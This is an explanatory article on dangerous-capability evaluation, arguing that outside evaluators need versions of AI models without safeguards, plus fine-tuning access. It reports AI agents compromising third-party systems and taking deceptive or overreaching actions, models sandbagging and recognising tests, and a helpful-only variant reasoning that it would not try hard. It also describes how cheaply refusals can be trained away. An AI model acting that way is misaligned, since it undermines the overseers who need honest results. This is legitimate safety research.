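# Giving Outside Evaluators AI Models Without Safeguards and the Right to Fine-Tune Them

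## What outside testers examine and what a developer can withhold

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let some outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities. In these tests, usually called dangerous capability evaluations, the external evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, break into a protected computer network or escape its operators' control. What they can find depends a good deal on what the developer gives them, which is often just the product that customers will use.

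Suppose an evaluator asks the product for a route to a nerve agent, and it refuses. The model may be able to give a working answer but have been trained to decline, or it may be unable to give one at all. The evaluator cannot tell from the reply which is true.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, put numbers on this with four models from 2024. They started from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which probe knowledge relevant to weapons but look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and put those to the same four models. GPT-4o complied with half. The other three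 complied with only 10 to 15%, so on refusals alone o1 and Gemini looked alike, although o1 had done far better on the chemistry. (The multiple-choice score is only a floor for what a model knows, and picking an answer from a list is a long way from guiding somebody through a synthesis.)

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes the same obstacle in laboratory experiments on pruned models, in which researchers had deleted some of the numbers that make up the network. After pruning, some models refused nearly everything to do with harmful content, even requests merely to recognise or explain a harm. The researchers could not tell whether the abilities had survived behind what they call a "refusal gate", so they used prefilling, which meant writing the opening words of the answer themselves and letting the model continue.

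Some evaluators are government bodies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Private evaluators include METR, which measures AI agents' ability to carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend.

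### From pretraining to account bans

A model begins as a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. Most of the information the model can give about chemistry or software comes from this stage, including dangerous information unless the developer filtered it out. After pretraining, the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction training teaches it to do so, using example exchanges and rewards for good answers.

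Refusal training uses the same methods to teach a model to decline requests for dangerous help. The developer either has the model imitate written refusals (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards the responses that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Models vary a lot in how reliably they refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get past the safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

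In practice the stages overlap. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines models that received safety measures during pretraining. For some of them, a special tag marks harmful text, and generation stops when the model produces the tag; the developer can then show the user a stock refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore have no saved earlier copy of a model that is complete except for its refusals. As Bowen and colleagues point out, a developer who wants a helpful-only model, one that follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones, may have to make it specially.

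All of this is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the trained refusals. Other safeguards are outside the weights. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which also includes the user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The simplest safeguard outside the weights is the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.

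Classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller AI models, that check a model's inputs and outputs and intervene when they detect a forbidden subject. They can make a large difference, as they do with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* explains that these are two configurations of the same underlying model, and that Fable is the public one with stricter safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screen prompts to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. If a prompt is flagged, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, with a message about the switch. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers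 flagged the cyber tasks and sent them to Opus 4.8. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

The next layer out is monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live exchange. Some classifiers read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Others check the model's reasoning and actions as it works and halt anything that looks unauthorised. The last layer is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw access.

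The layers can also affect one another. OpenAI trained Astra to have an adjustable boundary for refusals, and sets it more cautiously for users it has flagged as high-risk. An evaluator who asks about exploits all day could presumably be flagged too, and would then be testing a more cautious model than most customers have.

The location of a safeguard matters when a developer decides what to give an evaluator. The developer can switch off classifiers and account limits for one evaluator without changing the model, but removing trained refusals requires another set of weights.

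### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated computer network that the model has to break into without human help. It has stronger security controls than an earlier AISI simulation, and AISI did not plant a way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these runs and warns that the results do not describe the public versions with safeguards engaged.

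A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI built one after agents working on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of a third party, Hugging Face. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that, again without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked honeypots in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own models in a simulation, and METR gives little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misbehaviour. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which draws on other kinds of evidence, also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial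 scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Safeguard testers check whether a model's protections hold against someone trying to bypass them. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak.

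Which layers are present matters a great deal in a test like this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launches an index of how reliably models refuse. It queries closed models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on local machines with no classifiers, because a motivated attacker would run them that way. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests; otherwise a model that refused everything would come top.

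A refusal is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it is closer to a missing answer. An evaluator who marks it as a failure in a capability test will understate what the model can do.

### Levels of access and the four requests

Evaluators use three terms from software testing to describe how much access they have to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities it assigns to each word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the result.

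Fine-tuning is hard to classify in this scheme. It means training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes the weights. Casper and colleagues list it under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for cases where the evaluator also sets the loss function, the formula whose value training reduces. The two classifications differ less than this suggests, because Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which evaluators can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights, and they call this a very light shade of grey. Fine-tuning through a developer's interface fits that description, so grey-box seems the better label for it.

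Depth of access is also separate from the choice of model version. An evaluator who can only query a model has black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, even if the model is helpful-only and its classifiers are off. They drew up the scheme partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

A good measurement requires elicitation as well as access. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated tries or further training. Too little of it leads to under-elicitation, a result below the model's real ability. For agent tests, much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, a memory and repeated steps so that it can act and not just reply. Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and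 writes, the model is allowed to use. In its cyber tests, AISI found that a higher token limit meaningfully raised its estimate of how long a task the models could manage, so earlier estimates at lower limits had probably been too low.

A low score can also result from sandbagging, which means that a model performs below its ability on a test, either by its own strategy or because somebody trained it to. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra could strategically underperform without being caught when pushed to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. The model was following adversarial instructions, which is different from sandbagging unprompted.

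What evaluators ask developers for, beyond the customer's product, comes down to four things:

- A version without safeguards. This can mean the ordinary weights with the classifiers off, a helpful-only model, or both together. People use "unmitigated" for all of these, so the word is of little use until somebody says which safeguards are gone.
- Permission to fine-tune the model on data of the evaluator's choosing, without a filter on that data.
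- Control over sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Evaluators want to adjust that procedure, draw many answers to the same question and see the log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities). They also want to set the reasoning budget, which is how much text the model may generate to think before it answers or acts.
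- Tools and a computing budget for agent tests, so that the model can run code, use a scaffold suited to the task and keep working for as long as a serious attempt would take.

A developer can also withhold information and delay access to the model. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, training data, source code and internal test results "outside-the-box" access, because an evaluator can't get these by querying the model. Delays limit which versions of the model evaluators can test. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release, when the company might already have been using earlier versions internally for some time.

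## The case for testing a model that no customer will use

Of these four requests, the one for a version without safeguards needs the most defending, because customers will never use that version. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Safeguards lower the score that a model gets on a test of dangerous capabilities.
2. Safeguards can fail, and people can sometimes remove them.
3. So a test of the protected model can understate the harm that the model could do.
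4. The developer's own tests of the unprotected model are not enough.
5. So outside evaluators need the unprotected version.

The first three claims are about measurement and the last two are about trust. Many people could accept the first three and still think the developer should do the measuring.

### How refusals hide an ability

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a cyber test, and the developer treats 50% as the point where a model becomes dangerous. The public version refuses 70% of the tasks. If it refuses tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't at the same rate, it solves 60% of the remaining 30%, which is 18% of the whole test. The evaluator then records a score far below the danger threshold, even though the model is capable of exceeding it.

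A model with ability *c* and refusal rate *r* scores *c*(1 − *r*), so it falls below a threshold *t* when *r* is greater than 1 − *t*/*c*. With the numbers above, that is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth. The model would therefore look safe if it refused slightly more than a sixth of the tasks, far fewer than 70%.

Assuming that refusals are spread evenly across the tasks is a simplification, but the test is unreliable without that assumption too. If the spread is uneven, the model could score anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how many of the tasks it attempts it can solve. Leaving refusals out of the count would give 18 out of 30, or 60%, but this corrects the score only if refusals are spread evenly. Refusal training targets the most dangerous requests, so the remaining tasks are probably the mildest ones, and the corrected score would describe only those.

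According to Bowen and colleagues, safeguards fail through jailbreaks, the fine-tuning services that some developers sell to customers, and theft of the weights by hackers or insiders. People dispute how often attackers could succeed in these ways against the best-protected models, but the argument so far depends only on their sometimes succeeding.

Testing the unprotected version is useful mainly when the public version scores low. If the public version scores 55% with all its safeguards on, the evaluator already knows that the model is over the 50% line, and testing the unprotected version adds little.

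Removing the refusals might damage the model, and the unprotected version would then understate the danger too. Bowen and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning Meta's openly available Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. Refusals fell sharply, and accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. This is somewhat reassuring, but the ability to recall chemistry is easier to preserve than, for example, the ability to complete a long task.

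### Reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish two sets of results for each model, one from before the developer applies safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one from after ("post-mitigation"), because the right response depends on both. If the unprotected model lacks a dangerous ability, weak refusals are more of a concern for the developer's next model than for this one. If it has the ability and the public version refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through an API, but should keep the weights private and well guarded. If it has the ability and the public version refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it in any form until the safeguards improve.

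They applied this to the four models in their chemistry study, using the multiple-choice score as a stand-in for a pre-mitigation result. If the danger threshold is 60% accuracy, GPT-4o falls in the worst group because it scores above the threshold and complies too often. OpenAI's o1 scores about as high but refuses well, so OpenAI should focus on protecting its weights and looking for new ways around its safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro score below the threshold and also refuse well, and the team suggests that even releasing their weights might be safe. If the threshold is 80%, all four models score below it, but OpenAI would still need to improve GPT-4o's refusals before building a more capable model.

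The team rightly says that these are illustrations, not safety verdicts. A multiple-choice score is weak grounds for releasing weights that nobody can later recall. The shift between the two danger thresholds is also large, and the two results for each model can't show whether it is safe to release until somebody decides how much ability is too much.

Bowen and colleagues then looked at what companies had published by early 2025, and found very few paired results:

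- OpenAI came closest. Its report on o1 compared versions before and after mitigation, with scores and methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models on the same kinds of weapons tasks, but didn't say how often that version still refused. It published no matching results for the protected version.
- Google reported dangerous capability results only for the protected Gemini 1.5. It said that refusals had become more frequent, without giving a rate. Meanwhile its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove.
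- Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risk from Llama 3.1, and left unclear which version it had tested. In a separate cyber study it described models as running "without guardrails", but they kept refusing.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of dangerous capability tests on either kind of version.

Meta's cyber study is the most useful of these cases for an evaluator because it shows that a label such as "without guardrails" guarantees very little. Bowen and colleagues propose a minimum standard that a pre-mitigation model should comply fully with any request it can carry out. An evaluator can check this by counting refusals.

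The survey found outside evaluators in a similar position. METR and the UK's AISI had mostly tested versions with safeguards, possibly because developers gave them nothing else. That has changed in some cases. For example, AISI has tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### Who asked for what

The requests grew more specific over about a year. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers needed. Authors at AI companies had worked on their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics had that kind of access in 1 of 18. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. One said that a study of how models respond to fine-tuning couldn't go ahead without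 a practical way to fine-tune them.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would let them fine-tune models, choose among sampling methods, and see a model's raw scores for each possible next token. It would also provide stable versions, better information about what each model is, and "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Model families are the closest item on their list to a model without safeguards.

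The researchers also found that many evaluations at the time needed only the ability to send prompts and collect answers, preferably after some fine-tuning, which weakens the case for deeper access. They saw plenty of useful work still to do that way. But the papers dated from before mid-April 2023, when models were far weaker, and the researchers doubted that testing behaviour alone would be enough in future.

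Casper and colleagues argued for much more access in 2024. They focused more on access to a model's internals than on which version evaluators get, but two of their points apply directly here. First, an evaluator who can only query a product can't study its input and output filters separately from the model behind them. Second, developers try to train harmful abilities away, but a little fine-tuning can bring them back, so evaluators should be able to fine-tune models to look for dormant abilities. They also worried that norms tend to last once regulators adopt them, and cited a 2021 submission in which Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act, argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code.

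The most concrete list is the UK government's. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, asks developers for:

- a helpful-only version of the model, alongside the version that they will deploy;
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off;
- access to a fine-tuning API.

The institute asks for both versions of the model because it wants to judge how dangerous the model might be and whether the existing safeguards are strong enough for that danger. It says evaluators need to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can to make either judgment.

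An evaluator without a helpful-only model can try to break the safeguards, and the institute lists this among its own methods. But that takes time, and tests are short. The institute's standard round, with hand-built prompts and new attacks, takes one to two weeks. If the attack fails, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but not much about the model. Switching the safeguards off lets the evaluator spend that time testing what the model can do.

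### Could developers do the testing themselves?

Developers have advantages in testing their own models. They know how the model was trained, they have the best tools for running it, and they don't have to send anything sensitive outside the company. The AI Security Institute concedes part of this when it asks to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results, so it can calibrate its own. OpenAI's o1 report also shows that a company can voluntarily test both versions and publish the comparison.

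When a helpful-only model exists only inside one company, outsiders can't check its capability scores and have to take the company's word for them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz describes a similar problem with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

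Companies also have reasons to be selective. Casper and colleagues note that deeper outside testing could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could harm a company's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable. A company may also publish too little without meaning to hide anything. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that many AI firms don't release enough for users and policymakers to understand what they evaluated. Government testers can also draw on national security information that a company may not have, which affects what they think to test.

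These arguments don't quite prove that outsiders need to handle the unprotected model, since a developer could run their tests on it and hand back the transcripts. This would prevent some selective reporting and keep the model in one place, but it would also let the developer see the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *Early lessons* asks for guarantees that companies won't log the institute's queries, for much the same reason. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) goes further, arguing that an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. Good elicitation also requires trying something, reading the transcript and trying something else, and an evaluator who has to submit each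 attempt to the developer will make fewer attempts.

The argument supports hands-on access for somebody outside the company, but it doesn't show that every outside evaluator should have it. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give pre-mitigation models to government agencies that work on AI safety, under strict security rules. The agencies would publish summaries, and companies would at least tell the public whether a model had crossed a given threshold. Giving this access to a private evaluator such as METR would need a separate argument, probably based on expertise or on the value of having a tester that is neither the company nor a government.

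### Does the unprotected result exaggerate the danger?

A developer could fairly complain that the 60% score comes from a model no customer will use. Customers will get the version that scores 18%, and most of them will never try to get around its safeguards. If a newspaper reports only the 60%, readers will overestimate what people can do with the product.

That is a good reason to publish both scores rather than measure only one. The unprotected score measures what somebody could do with the model if the safeguards were gone. How much this matters for actual risk depends on how likely the safeguards are to be gone, which the score doesn't measure. The protected score, as Bowen and colleagues point out, gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because nobody can try every jailbreak and people keep inventing new ones.

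The real risk does not necessarily lie between the two scores. The unprotected score isn't an upper limit, because better prompts, tools or fine-tuning might raise it. It can also overstate the risk for reasons unrelated to safeguards, since answering test questions is not the same as helping a person carry out an attack. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. It uses them to find areas of concern, then follows up with expert testers and with studies of whether people do better on a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

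The complaint is harder to answer when it is based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. A developer needs only one argument that works. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which requires testing the version without safeguards. Or it can argue that the safeguards hold, and then it might reasonably ask why anyone needs to know what the model can do without them. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people plan, including for the worst case in which the safeguards fail.

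This reply is strongest when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. If the developer already accepts that it is and protects it accordingly, there is less to gain from another test that confirms it. Even then, the size of the danger matters, because it determines how strong the safeguards need to be and how much a theft of the weights would harm everyone else.

### Which test needs which version

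Some tests need the deployed model. Evaluators cannot test safeguards on a model that has none. A propensity test on a helpful-only model is of little use, because that model was trained differently and its tendencies may not carry over to the deployed one. Evaluators therefore need the helpful-only model in addition to the deployed model.

| Kind of test | Question | Version to test |
|---|---|---|
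| Capability | What could someone do with the model if its safeguards failed? | Helpful-only model with classifiers off; the ordinary weights will do if they rarely refuse the tasks |
| Safeguards | Can an attacker get past the protections? | Deployed version with every layer on, then with single layers off to see which one does the work |
| Propensity | What does the model tend to do when nobody tells it to misbehave? | The weights that customers or staff really use, with their usual instructions |
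| Human uplift | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | Helpful-only model for the worst case, deployed version for ordinary users |

Choosing which version of a model to test is hardest for propensity tests. When a monitor halts an agent, evaluators can't see what the agent was about to do, which is presumably why OpenAI ran its honeypot test without the production safeguards. For these tests, an evaluator wants the ordinary weights, refusal training included, with outer safeguards such as monitors switched off. A second run with those safeguards on would show whether they catch the bad behaviour.

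Removing safeguards doesn't fix the main weakness of these tests, however. Apollo Research (2026) describes "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly, for instance by acting more safely when tested. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in a propensity test, with or without safeguards. Apollo proposes giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internals.

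The right version to test may also be one that no customer ever sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while the company is still using it in-house. An evaluator who received only the public version and its helpful-only counterpart, a few weeks before launch, would be too late to catch that.

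### Access and evidence

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair objection to stopping at access, and the think tank asks how to make sure the results are useful.

In the worked example, an evaluator with a helpful-only model that can solve 60% of the tasks might have only a few days and a poor scaffold. If the evaluator draws out a third of the model's ability, the score is 20%. That is nearly the same wrong answer as before, and the evaluator may trust it more because the safeguards were off this time.

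Outside evaluators are often short of time. The AI Security Institute can run its lightest, automated tests in a few days, but it has low confidence that they show the most a model can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's CAISI lack both the time and the model access that rigorous testing requires. More time wouldn't solve the problem raised in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which says that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

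Readers also need to know what access the evaluator had and for how long. A 20% result from three days with a helpful-only model means something different from a 20% result from a month with the public product. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for a network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand and trust a result. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access. It also asks them to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find.

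These conditions matter more as access improves, because a report based on deep access sounds authoritative even when the work behind it is poor. Casper and colleagues want deeper access than almost anyone, but they call such access necessary but not sufficient. They warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in a system.

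## Versions of a model with fewer safeguards

An evaluator who reports testing a model "without safeguards" could mean any of at least seven set-ups, from the released product with its filters off to a raw network not yet trained to answer questions. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the developer has removed.

| Version | How the developer produces it | What may still hide an ability | What it suits |
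|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off | Disables the classifiers for one account; the weights stay the same | Trained refusals, system prompt | Capability tests that the model rarely refuses; finding which layer stops an attack |
| System prompt changed | Deletes or rewrites the standing instructions | Trained refusals, any classifiers still on | Comparing the app with the API; some propensity tests |
| Account enforcement lifted | Exempts the account from bans and from stricter treatment of flagged users | Trained refusals, any classifiers still on | Long campaigns of attacks on the safeguards |
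| Refusals reduced in one field | Loosens the classifiers for that field, or trains a more willing variant | Refusals in every other field | Capability and uplift tests within the field |
| Helpful-only model | Trains the refusals away, or leaves refusal training out | Leftover hesitation, damage from the extra training, missing knowledge | Worst-case capability and uplift tests |
| Early checkpoint | Keeps a copy of the weights from partway through training | Unfinished training, perhaps some refusals | Tracking how an ability or tendency grows |
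| Base model | Keeps a copy from the end of pretraining | Poor instruction-following, missing knowledge | Finding out what pretraining alone taught; a starting point for fine-tuning |

This order is rough, because developers can combine these versions, and a checkpoint from late in training may refuse more requests than a helpful-only model.

### Changes outside the weights

Some of the first outside tests of Claude Fable 5 ran with its filters on, which makes the scores hard to interpret. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the benchmarking firm Vals AI. Vals published one set of scores that included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set measures what Fable's own weights can do. Fable also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up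 of long tasks. The switch to Opus could happen in the middle of a task and was noted only in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't read the log would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

LatchBio, a biology software company, had a similar experience with Fable 5.1, which refused every long-horizon task in LatchBio's benchmarks. The model almost always refused work on pathogens and refused some analysis of how human gene variants affect drug response, but it wrote routine data-processing code. Correcting a score by assuming that refusals are spread evenly across the tasks would be badly wrong here.

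A filter's effect also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that when a request is flagged, the apps automatically fall back to Opus, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. The API suits an evaluator better because blocked requests are easy to count.

Switching off the filters makes little difference on tasks that seldom trigger them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, and that its less restricted counterpart scored 75.3%.

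Evaluators can't detect every safeguard by counting refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a restriction on help with frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the restriction with a visible fallback to Opus. An evaluator who measured Fable's skill at AI research before the change could have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best. To rule that out, evaluators need the developer to list every active safeguard, including any that users can't see.

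The system prompt is the easiest safeguard layer to remove, and an evaluator with API access can often query the model without it. Charnock and colleagues point out that seeing the prompt helps an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do a task or has been instructed not to for safety reasons.

Lifting account enforcement matters because an evaluator's normal work looks like abuse. By default, even Anthropic's vetted Mythos customers must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Monitoring interferes with a test only if the developer acts on it, by closing the account or by making the model more cautious, as OpenAI does with Astra for users it has flagged.

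Anthropic also loosens safeguards one field at a time, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. This approach is enough for many tests within a field, but weapons projects span several fields. Anthropic's chemistry experts found Mythos 5 especially useful for choosing agents, following synthesis procedures, and planning purchases and secrecy. A variant with looser rules for life science might still refuse to help a user buy materials discreetly, which would stop a test of the whole project at that step.

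### What "unmitigated" can mean

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but they are different versions. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1, including its trained refusals, and Anthropic found that it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says more accurately that Mythos relaxes certain safeguards in certain fields.

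Anthropic is similarly inconsistent about which copy of the model produced the results. It says in its summary of the risk evaluations that it ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but in the detailed account that follows, it says that several scores and most of the human experts' work came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. This is probably an editing mistake, but anyone who reads only the summary will get the wrong idea about which snapshot the experts tested.

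Bowen and colleagues expect a pre-mitigation model to comply fully and to do at least as well as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. Mythos 5.1 doesn't comply fully, and its helpful-only version may not quite meet either expectation.

### Making a helpful-only model

A developer that trained helpfulness and refusal together can make a helpful-only model in two ways. It can train the refusals out of the finished model, which is quicker but adds training that the released model never had. Or it can return to the point before the joint training and repeat that training without the refusal examples. This takes longer, and the resulting model may differ from the released one in other ways too. Anthropic describes its own variants as having harmlessness "trained away", which suggests the first method.

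Removing a model's refusals can take very little training. To make their helpful-only Llama models, Bowen and colleagues trained on 55 harmful requests, each with a detailed answer, for four or eight passes. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the percentages before and after this training. AdvBench is a standard set of harmful requests.

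| Llama model | Correct on multiple-choice chemistry | Refused on unsafe chemistry questions | Refused on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 22 → 23 | 74 → 8 | 98 → 1 |
| 3.2, 3B | 28 → 29 | 84 → 3 | 99 → 2 |
| 3.1, 8B | 54 → 52 | 80 → 8 | 99 → 0 |
| 3.1, 70B | 64 → 64 | 46 → 8 | 85 → 6 |
| 3.3, 70B | 66 → 66 | 64 → 21 | 69 → 5 |

In the last row, the altered Llama 3.3 refused almost no AdvBench prompts but still refused a fifth of the unsafe chemistry questions. An evaluator who had checked it only on AdvBench would have started a chemistry test without knowing that the model still refused some of the questions.

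The results on open-ended chemistry questions are harder to interpret. The 3B model stopped refusing almost entirely, yet its share of correct answers fell from 18% to 8%. The extra training may have done some damage, but there were only 39 questions, so the drop was from seven correct answers to three. The automatic grader also made mistakes. Before the extra training, the model was recorded as refusing 84% of the questions and answering 18% correctly, which can't both be right. The team put little trust in these figures, which seems right.

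Some tests require a helpful-only model, even an imperfect one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so its responses did not show whether it could do them. The helpful-only version attempted them and performed far below the level an autonomous campaign would require.

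### Defects that developers have reported

Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help), its uplift trials and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It says that it did not directly compare this version with the final model, but expected the two to have broadly similar abilities in the areas of risk. That guess is reasonable, but relying on it is a weakness in Anthropic's evidence, since much of what the company knows about how far Mythos 5 could help a weapons maker comes from the earlier version.

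Anthropic did check whether the variant was holding back. It took 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, and had another Claude model score each for signs of refusal or low effort. Researchers then read the nine that scored above a set level. Eight came from the helpful-only version:

- In six, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper attempt.
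- In two, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use.

Eight out of 1,700 is under half a percent, but the true number could be higher because the grader might have missed cases and hesitation doesn't always show up in written reasoning. Anthropic argues that the effect on its results was small because the hesitation rarely seemed to make the work worse, the model was open about the limits of its answers, and several of the most important tests involved nothing harmful enough to refuse. The model's openness is less reassuring than the other two reasons, since a model can describe the limits of a weak answer without revealing that it could have given a better one.

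In another transcript, the variant did the task partly because it looked like a safety test. If that happens often, a helpful-only model could be more willing to comply in an obvious benchmark than in a realistic exercise with human experts. The exercise would then understate what the model can do.

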